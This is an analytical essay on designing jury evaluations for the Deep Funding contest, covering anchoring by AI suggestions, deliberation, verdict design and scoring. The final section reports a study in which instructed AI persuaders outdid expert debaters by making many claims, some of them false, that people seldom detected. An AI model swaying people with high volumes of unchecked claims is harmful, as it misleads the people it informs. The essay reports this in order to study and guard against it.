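In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran the experiment closest to a jury contest, with 410 paid annotators. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes from a set applied to each. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

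The majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they were shown them. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested themes when they worked unaided and on 38% when the themes were already highlighted. An organiser who saw only the 38% figure might think the annotators were unusually reliable.

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the annotators' labels. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The model hadn't changed, so the whole improvement came from the labels moving closer to its suggestions. Annotators applied one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them. Some suggestions may have reminded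 annotators of themes they had missed, and maintainers who know their own code may be less swayed than paid annotators. Even so, in a contest the same shift would raise the score of any competitor whose model resembled the one that made the suggestions.

### The redesigned jury app

Niemerg built the 2026 app, Verdict, to fix the trial's problems. Each of its main features addresses a real source of error but could also introduce an error that competitors can foresee.

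| Feature | Error it reduces | Predictable error it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors pick the three most valuable projects from a list, then get seven random ones | Too little data on the projects that will receive the most money | Extra attention to projects near the top of the list |
| A summary of each project | Guesses about unfamiliar software | Judgements that follow the summary's emphasis |
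| An AI model's choice, multiplier and reasons beside each comparison | Careless or extreme multipliers | Answers close to the AI model's |
| A button to skip a comparison | Noise from jurors who don't know the projects | Verdicts on obscure projects mostly from people who use them |
| A list of dependencies with weights filled in | Fatigue and oversights in long lists | Starting values that nobody changes |

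The app sorted the list in the first row by estimated value, and one juror noticed that the top projects got disproportionate attention. Niemerg had intended this, because those projects would receive most of the money. A random order would remove this advantage, but jurors already found the list of 98 projects daunting.

Jurors liked the summaries best. Without guidance, a language model had written promotional text, so Niemerg gave it four sample summaries of projects at different levels of importance, along with each project's rank in Gasquez's weights. The new summaries were more factual, with details such as a program's market share. But a juror could also infer from their tone how highly an earlier model had ranked the project. Organisers could have the language model answer the same factual questions about every project without telling it the rank.

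Niemerg meant the AI recommendation as a "calibration anchor", which is similar to the reference award that made jurors' awards more consistent in the damages experiments. It may well reduce extreme answers like 999. If the app showed the recommendation only after jurors had entered their own answers, organisers could measure how much each juror's answer then changed.

Skipping is probably the least harmful feature, but it changes which jurors judge each project. In the wallet and cryptography library example, jurors who have never heard of the library might have said 8 without thinking. If they skip instead, the remaining jurors know more about the library but may also be fond of it. Organisers should record skips, because when most jurors skip a project, its weight is less certain than its few verdicts suggest.

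Maintainers had previously faced long lists full of irrelevant tools, and the filled-in lists made an impossible task manageable. Competitors soon treated the starting weights as the best guide to the jury, as one explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The spread of those weights depended partly on Niemerg's instructions to the language model that compared the dependencies. He suggested multipliers of 2 to 5 for similar dependencies and up to 10,000 for extreme cases. If he had suggested smaller multipliers, the lists would probably have been flatter, and maintainers who corrected only a few entries would have left them mostly that way.

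Organisers can't count on jurors becoming warier after they catch a mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had filled in. Seeing errors in the first three tables did little to change how they treated the next seven. Among those who answered a survey about AI, the people who liked AI less corrected more entries and were more accurate overall. Jurors' confidence isn't a good guide either. Schroeder's annotators felt surer of their answers when they had suggestions, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as they did without them.

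### A procedure and its cost in verdicts

Suppose 20 jurors have to supply the final score for 100 pairs of projects. Together they would need to give 100 verdicts, one per pair, and the safeguards below would require more.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ask for order, then for size on a sample of pairs | 50 extra verdicts |
| Randomise sides | None |
| Randomise starting values in dependency lists | None, if maintainers are filling in the lists anyway |
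| Give some jurors a blank page | None, but probably more skipped questions |
| Ask about every pair again in other words | 100 extra verdicts |
| Show each juror what their answers imply | 20 second looks, counted here as one verdict each |
| Score only the pairs whose order survives | Perhaps 20 of the 100 pairs |

Jurors first say only which project deserves more, not how much more. Gasquez recommends such binary questions in his notes on Deep Funding, because asking "how much better" makes answers depend on order and leaves jurors using different scales. The answers also give a rough ranking that helps organisers choose the later questions. *Significance of the Order of Pairwise Comparisons in AHP* (2022) examined a method for turning comparisons into weights. It found that arranging questions by such a ranking usually gave more consistent answers and weights that experts found more credible.

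Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026), in *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, count the comparisons that different designs need. Linking n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons, comparing each item with the top two takes 2n − 3, and comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2. For 98 projects, the totals are 97, 193 and 4,753. In a simulated example with seven items, the top-two design withstood errors best, both when all comparisons were equally error-prone and when comparisons between close items were moderately more so. That design would suit Verdict's jurors, who could name the most valuable projects but disliked naming the least valuable one.

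Knowing which project jurors prefer isn't enough to set the weights. If every juror prefers A to B, the usual formula pushes A's strength towards infinity, even if A is only slightly better. Organisers therefore also need some answers about how much better one project is than another. If individual answers typically miss the average by a factor of five, the average of 50 will be off by a factor of about 1.26, which is accurate enough to set the overall spread of the weights but not to judge single projects. Asking jurors to split 100 points between two projects would be safer than letting them type a multiplier. A split of 80 to 20 means 4 times as much, and one extra point for the winner changes little, whereas a multiplier of 999 would require a split of 99.9 to 0.1. Jurors would still favour round numbers, but the scale has an upper limit and an obvious midpoint.

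Randomly swapping which option appears on the left makes a juror's preference for one side cancel out on average, but it also makes real differences in quality look smaller. *OSCAR* (2026) gives the size of this loss for options of nearly equal quality. If D is the difference between a juror's chances of picking the left and the right option when both are equally good, the measured sensitivity to quality falls by a fraction D². A juror who picks the left option 60% of the time in such cases has a D of 0.2, which lowers the measured sensitivity by only 4%. At 75%, D is 0.5 and the loss is 25%. Recording which side each option appeared on and including it in the fit recovers the lost sensitivity.

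Starting values don't cancel out in this way. Suppose a maintainer thinks two dependencies deserve equal credit, a ratio of 1, and the app randomly shows her a starting ratio of 2 or 8. If she moves halfway towards the starting ratio on the logarithmic scale, she answers 1.4 or 2.8. Her average answer is 2, which is still too high. But organisers can tell that she moved halfway, because her answers differ by a factor of 2 while the starting ratios differ by a factor of 4, and they can then work back to 1.

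Reliably detecting a pull of that size would take about 160 answers if individual answers vary by a little over two doublings. The 2026 lists had about 44 dependencies each, so four lists would supply enough answers, though organisers would want more than four people. Organisers should tell maintainers beforehand that the app has altered some values.

Organisers can randomly assign some jurors to work without AI recommendations or starting values. The simplest arrangement is to base the final score on those jurors and let competitors train on the others' verdicts, so that a model that has learned to copy the suggestions loses its advantage. Schroeder's unaided annotators took no longer than the others, but a maintainer with a blank list of 70 dependencies would need more time. She could fill in a random handful of entries from scratch before seeing the starting values for the rest.

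To test whether wording affects verdicts, organisers can first ask jurors "Has A or B been more valuable to Ethereum's success?" and later ask which has been less valuable. The two questions mean the same thing, so the wording gives jurors no good reason to change their verdict. The app can also swap the sides in the second question to test for both effects at once, but organisers then won't know which effect changed an answer. Giving the two wordings to different jurors would avoid the 100 extra verdicts, but it would reveal only average effects, not which verdicts were unstable.

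After a juror finishes, the app can show the weights and dollar amounts that follow from her answers. A quarter of the 2026 round's $350,000 is $87,500, which is easier to judge than 999. The app can also point out the answer that conflicts most with the others. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) describes someone comparing six summer houses. The full set of answers passed the usual consistency test, but checking after every answer showed that the seventh was worth reconsidering. Organisers should keep the original verdict alongside any revision, because a juror who sees dollar amounts may start choosing answers to produce the payment she wants.

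*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses language models to judge research ideas in pairs. It presents each pair in both orders, ranks the ideas using only the pairs where the same idea wins both times, and reports the other pairs separately. It counts each pair once because two answers from the same judge aren't independent. A jury contest could do the same with its two wordings.

A juror can pass the screen without having a real opinion, because someone who guesses will give the same answer twice half the time. If 20 of 100 pairs of answers fail, jurors may have guessed on 40 pairs, and 20 of the 80 surviving verdicts may be guesses that happened to match.

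Averaging the answers to the two wordings would reduce the incentive to predict inflated ratios but not remove it. If one wording doubles a ratio and the other doesn't, the average is still too high by a factor of 1.4, and a competitor who reports the correct ratio would lose 0.12 per comparison instead of 0.48. If organisers penalise only predictions outside the range of the two answers, that competitor loses nothing, but neither does one who predicts the doubled ratio. This is another reason to rank models mainly on order and to set the spread of the weights separately.

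With all these steps, the 100 pairs would take 270 verdicts. At the trial's median of 2.8 minutes per vote on major projects, each of the 20 jurors would spend about 38 minutes. The 2026 app collected 200 comparisons between projects, so this procedure would need about a third more verdicts to cover half as many pairs. Organisers could use the full procedure only for the final score and collect training verdicts with a simpler one. Even under the full procedure, a juror who prefers the wallet because she knows its name will probably choose it in both wordings, on either side of the screen and without an AI suggestion.

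## Deliberation and second looks

A juror who prefers the wallet because she knows its name needs more than a reworded question. Organisers could, for example, give her facts about the library, an hour to think, or a discussion with a juror who disagrees. The evidence is mixed on whether these bring her closer to her considered verdict, the one she would endorse on reflection, and some kinds of discussion make verdicts worse.

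### Slower votes and live sessions

The designers of Deep Funding's 2025 trial disagreed about how long a juror should spend on each pair, with suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes. Jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes on pairs of major projects and 1.3 minutes on pairs of dependencies, and taking longer made little visible difference to their answers. When two jurors judged the same pair of major projects, the slower one rarely gave a very different answer, and any differences followed no pattern. On dependencies, the slower juror typically gave a smaller multiplier but seldom chose a different project.

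We would expect a smaller multiplier if thinking corrects exaggeration, but also if the juror was slow because she was unsure. At most 28 pairs of dependencies allow the comparison.

The trial can't show that thinking is useless either. Nobody timed the jurors directly, so their thinking time is measured as the gap between one vote and the next, which includes typing and interruptions. Jurors also chose their own pace, and if they spent longest on the pairs they found hardest, this could hide a real benefit of thinking. There were no considered verdicts to compare the votes with, so nobody could say whether the slower answers were better. Organisers could learn more by giving jurors random time limits.

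Niemerg's experience in 2026 points the other way. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he writes that the best data came from the programme leader's live sessions with maintainers. He thinks maintainers needed to talk through their reasoning because it is hard to define what impact means for a dependency. This is only his impression, and he had little to compare the sessions with, because maintainers working alone supplied almost no answers. The leader also coached maintainers on the interface, which could have improved their answers without any deliberation. The leader may also have passed on his own idea of impact, which would make the maintainers' answers look more consistent.

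In the app, Niemerg required the AI to argue the strongest case for each dependency before choosing between them, but the human jurors did not have to do this.

### Damages juries and start-up judges

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) compared what jurors in more than 500 mock juries thought before deliberating with what their juries decided. When juries set punitive damages in dollars, they systematically awarded more than their median member had wanted. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the dollar awards even more erratic. When juries instead rated how severe the punishment should be, deliberation made high ratings higher and low ratings lower.

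Discussion could inflate multipliers in the same way, since a juror can always argue that an important project deserves more. If jurors who would each have said 2 persuade one another to say 4, discussion has created a shared bias.

Discussion looks more useful in a study of professional investors. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, examined the internal records of an American firm that picks start-ups for a training programme and invests $150,000 to $200,000 in each. Staff first scored applicants out of 100 on their own, using only written material. The group then interviewed the top tenth and discussed each applicant, and its members submitted new scores separately.

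In the 13,518 solo scores, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university scored the start-up 8% to 11% higher than their colleagues did. Fitzgerald and Ray found no significant difference in the roughly 5,000 scores that followed group interviews. After the first interview, judges' scores for a start-up differed from their own earlier scores by 15% to 25% on average. Judges who had something in common with a founder were more likely to lower a high score.

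But by then the judges had both met the founders and heard their colleagues' opinions. The bias in the solo scores was strongest for start-ups with no revenue or with first-time founders, where the judges had little else to go on. Interviews might therefore have reduced the bias even without discussion.

Fitzgerald and Ray could also compare the judges' decisions with how the start-ups later performed, which is a check that a jury contest usually can't make. They compared 94 start-ups that the firm chose on its final group scores but would have rejected on solo scores with 88 that it rejected on group scores but would have chosen on solo scores. The 94 failed less often and raised more money. But unlike the 88, they had also received the firm's investment and twelve weeks of training, so some of their success may have come from being chosen.

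The investors talked together but gave their scores separately, whereas each mock jury had to settle on a single award. Organisers can copy the investors' procedure, because a juror who can enter her own number after the discussion has less reason to give in.

### Information, conformity and polarisation

A juror might change her verdict because somebody tells her that the wallet uses the library to sign transactions, or because the other jurors disagree with her and she would rather not argue. A considered verdict should reflect the fact about the library but not her reluctance to argue. It also shouldn't reflect polarisation, in which people who lean the same way push one another towards more extreme views.

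Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, limits the pressure to conform. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small moderated groups, where they can also question experts. They then survey the participants again. Participants don't have to agree, and they answer the final survey privately. But the change between the two surveys combines the effects of the reading, the experts and the conversation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the method also takes a lot of participants' time and is difficult to scale.

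A third survey between the reading and the conversation would help separate these effects. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 1,173 Americans. Everyone read a neutral account of a policy, such as live facial recognition by the police, and gave an opinion on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some people watched an unrelated video, some wrote answers to questions about their own reasoning, and some talked to a chatbot that asked such questions but offered no arguments. They gave their opinion again, discussed the policy by text in groups of three, and gave their opinion a third time.

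Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot moved by an average of 0.42 points, compared with 0.24 for those who had watched the video. During the discussion, the video watchers moved more. By the end, the average change was between 0.73 and 0.79 points in all three conditions. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some of the rethinking that discussion would have caused anyway. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that attitudes in citizens' juries changed more while people were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussion.

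Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did, perhaps because people reasoning by themselves tend to look for support for what they already think. Deep Funding's committee favours comparisons with strong written rationales, and writing one could harden a juror's first answer. In another experiment that Li and colleagues cite, people who had to explain step by step how a policy would work became more moderate, but listing reasons for their view didn't have this effect. This suggests it would be better to ask jurors to explain how a project works. A juror asked to explain how the wallet sends a payment would have to say what signs the transaction, and so might come across the library or notice a gap in her knowledge.

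Li and colleagues also report that groups had better discussions after using the chatbot. About 62% of them scored above the median group that had watched the video. The same language model played the chatbot and graded the discussions, so its grades may have favoured the kind of argument it had encouraged. The researchers checked those grades against another model's and against human ratings of 108 messages, but a group can discuss a question well and still reach the wrong answer.

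AI can also mediate the discussion itself. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a system for this with 5,734 participants. People write down their opinions, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one that would win a vote based on those rankings. Participants then criticise the statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their groups ended up less divided. Groups whose members only saw one another's opinions did not become less divided, so learning what other people think can't fully explain the effect.

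A jury can become less divided without becoming better. Five jurors who agree on a ratio of 8 may all be unaware of the library. The mediator also selects statements for predicted approval, so it has the same weakness as a reward model. A vague statement might win because nobody objects to it. Organisers could use such a system to summarise the jurors' reasons and still ask each juror for her own ratio.

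AI mediation wouldn't save the jurors much time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the mediation experiment, one question took about 15 minutes.

### Quick verdicts for training, deliberated verdicts for payment

Because deliberation is expensive, organisers could reserve it for the verdicts used to decide who gets paid. In this two-tier design, they would publish many quick verdicts for competitors to train on. They would also collect far fewer deliberated verdicts, keep them secret, and score submissions only against those.

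Basing payment on deliberated verdicts helps only if deliberation reduces the jurors' shared bias, because a competitor who expects to be paid this way will predict the considered ratio plus whatever shared bias survives deliberation. In the earlier example, the right ratio is 2 and jurors quickly say 4. If deliberation brings them down to 2.5, a competitor who reports 2 loses 0.05 points per comparison, compared with 0.48 when quick verdicts decide. If deliberation pushes them up to 6, as it might if they behave like the damages juries, the competitor loses 1.21.

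Ought, a research organisation, and the University of Oxford worked on the same prediction problem several years before Deep Funding. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that one careful judgement could take five hours of research, so the project collected many quick judgements to help predict the few slow ones. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) gathered more than 25,000 judgements from over 800 people, who estimated the probability that statements were true. For statements about quantities, such as the weight of a blue whale, participants answered within 15 seconds and could revise their answer after another minute and again after three more. For claims by American politicians, they had up to eight minutes in total and could search the web.

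To imitate a shortage of slow judgements, the researchers hid most of them from their prediction methods. On the questions about quantities, one simple method had a mean squared error of 0.098 when it trained on all the slow judgements and 0.114 when it trained on only 3% of them. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138, so with 3% of the slow judgements the method kept about 60% of its advantage over that baseline. On the political claims, it kept about 70% of a much smaller advantage.

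Evans and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their data were a poor test. People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones, perhaps partly because each slow answer began as an edit of a quick one and participants could stop early. They also couldn't tell lasting differences between people from noise, since the median participant answered only five or so questions. And with fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, their models couldn't learn from the questions' content. Language models have made this last problem much less serious, as Gasquez's success without any jury data suggests. A jury contest could avoid the problem of similar answers by using different people for the two tiers and choosing questions where new facts might matter.

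Evans and colleagues also scored a hypothetical model that had every correct answer and predicted that people would give it with complete confidence. On the questions about quantities, its error was 0.216, much worse than always predicting 50%, because people hedge. When its predictions also accounted for how confident people typically were, the error fell to 0.111. Similarly, a competitor who knows what each project deserves could lose to one who knows how a deliberating jury uses multipliers.

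### How to spend 100 juror-hours

Suppose a quick verdict takes three minutes, close to the trial's median for major projects. Suppose also that a deliberated verdict takes four jurors 45 minutes each, or three juror-hours per question: 15 minutes reading a file of facts and arguments, 10 answering alone, 15 in discussion and 5 on a final private answer.

The table compares a competitor who reports the considered ratio with one who copies a bias in the quick verdicts. It assumes that deliberation removes this bias, and that a group's average still typically misses the considered ratio by a factor of two in either direction. Let b be the bias and s the typical miss, both measured in doublings. The first competitor then outscores the second by b² per question on average, with a standard deviation of 2bs. Over m questions, her expected lead is b√m / (2s) standard deviations.

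| Hours on quick verdicts | Quick verdicts | Deliberated questions | Better competitor wins, if the bias is a factor of 2 | Better competitor wins, if the bias is a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 0 | Almost never | Almost never |
| 70 | 1,400 | 10 | 94% | 79% |
| 40 | 800 | 20 | 99% | 87% |
| 10 | 200 | 30 | Over 99% | 91% |

In the top row, the payment has to be based on quick verdicts, so adding more of them only makes the wrong competitor more certain to win. Ten deliberated questions are enough to reverse this. Moving from 20 to 30 adds little and cuts the training data by three quarters, so 40 hours of quick verdicts and 60 of deliberation is a reasonable split. With 20 jurors in the second tier, each would deliberate for three hours.

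These figures apply only to two clearly different competitors. Ranking a dozen similar models would take many more questions. Competitors also need a few examples of how deliberation changes a verdict. If the organisers publish the verdicts from before and after deliberation for 5 of the 20 questions, the remaining 15 would still be enough to identify the better competitor 97% of the time for the larger bias and 83% for the smaller one. A model might learn from those examples that jurors give a library more credit once they learn what depends on it, which is closer to learning a value than a habit.

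### Testing a changed verdict

A juror's later answer isn't necessarily the better one, so organisers can ask again a few weeks afterwards, away from the group. A change of mind can fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with people whose views on British policies had shifted during a conversation. AI persuaders had moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, but only 1.9 points remained after five to ten months. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4.

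A deliberated verdict may also fade because the juror forgets the facts behind it. Organisers could give half the jurors the file again at the retest and let the others answer from memory. If jurors with the file return to their deliberated ratio and the others drift towards their quick ratio, forgetting the facts probably caused the drift. If both groups drift, the discussion itself probably caused much of the change from the quick verdict to the deliberated one. Retesting all 80 individual answers from the 20 questions would take four hours, the same as collecting 80 quick verdicts.

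The juror can also judge the change herself. The app could show her answers from before and after deliberation, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which one she stands by and why. Jurors with no preference will choose the deliberated answer about half the time, so if 60 of 80 choose it, perhaps 40 of those choices reflect a real preference and the other 20 are chance. Her reason matters too, since "the wallet can't sign anything without it" supports a new verdict better than "the others convinced me".

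Another test is to have separate groups discuss the same question. In this invented example, the members of one group start with an average ratio of 1.5 in favour of the wallet, and the members of another start with an average of 4.

| What happens in both discussions | First group ends at | Second group ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Members learn that the wallet relies on the library | ½ | ½ |
| Members give in to the prevailing view in their group | 1.5 | 4 |
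| Members push one another further | 2 | 8 |
| Members find large numbers easier to defend | 8 | 8 |

Agreement within each group rises in every row, so it can't distinguish the rows. Li and colleagues found that the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed most after the chatbot, by 0.56 points compared with 0.37 after the video, but this doesn't show whether different groups moved closer to each other. Agreement between groups counts against conformity and polarisation, but it doesn't rule out the bottom row, where every group makes the same mistake, or a slanted file that misleads both groups in the same way. Having different people write the two files would help with the slant. Repeating three of the questions with a second group would leave 17 different questions in the 60-hour budget.

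If different groups don't converge on the same answer, organisers should count each group as roughly one verdict, however many people were in it. Four jurors who agree after discussing a case together provide much less information than four who reach the same answer separately.

### When an AI assistant persuades the jury

Jurors will probably want an AI assistant to explain unfamiliar software, and its explanations can also persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed AI systems to change people's minds by supplying information, and compared them with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

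The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. The AI's advantage over humans was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), so expert jurors may have some protection, but probably not much.

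An assistant that isn't told to persuade might have a weaker effect, but competitors could still exploit it. They could ask the same model about the wallet and the library, read the arguments that jurors are likely to hear, and predict the verdict from them.

Organisers could give each project its own assistant, using the same model and the same limits on the number of claims and message length. Each assistant would have to cite the file for every claim, and the other could challenge it. The limits would prevent one side from winning by volume, while the citations and challenges are meant to help jurors recognise false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, so their results don't show whether two would cancel each other's influence.

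The chatbot that only asked questions is a safer choice for most jurors. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, its users changed their opinions no more overall than people who watched the video, which suggests that it didn't steer them much. Jurors could get their facts separately, from a file that people on both sides had checked.

Organisers who want opposing assistants can test them by setting unequal limits on the number of claims each can make. They could allow the wallet's assistant up to 24 claims and the library's up to 12 for half the jurors, and reverse the limits for the rest. If the first half say the wallet deserves 3 times as much as the library and the second half say 1.5 times, the change in limits alone has doubled the ratio. The organisers should then withdraw the assistants before collecting verdicts that decide payment.
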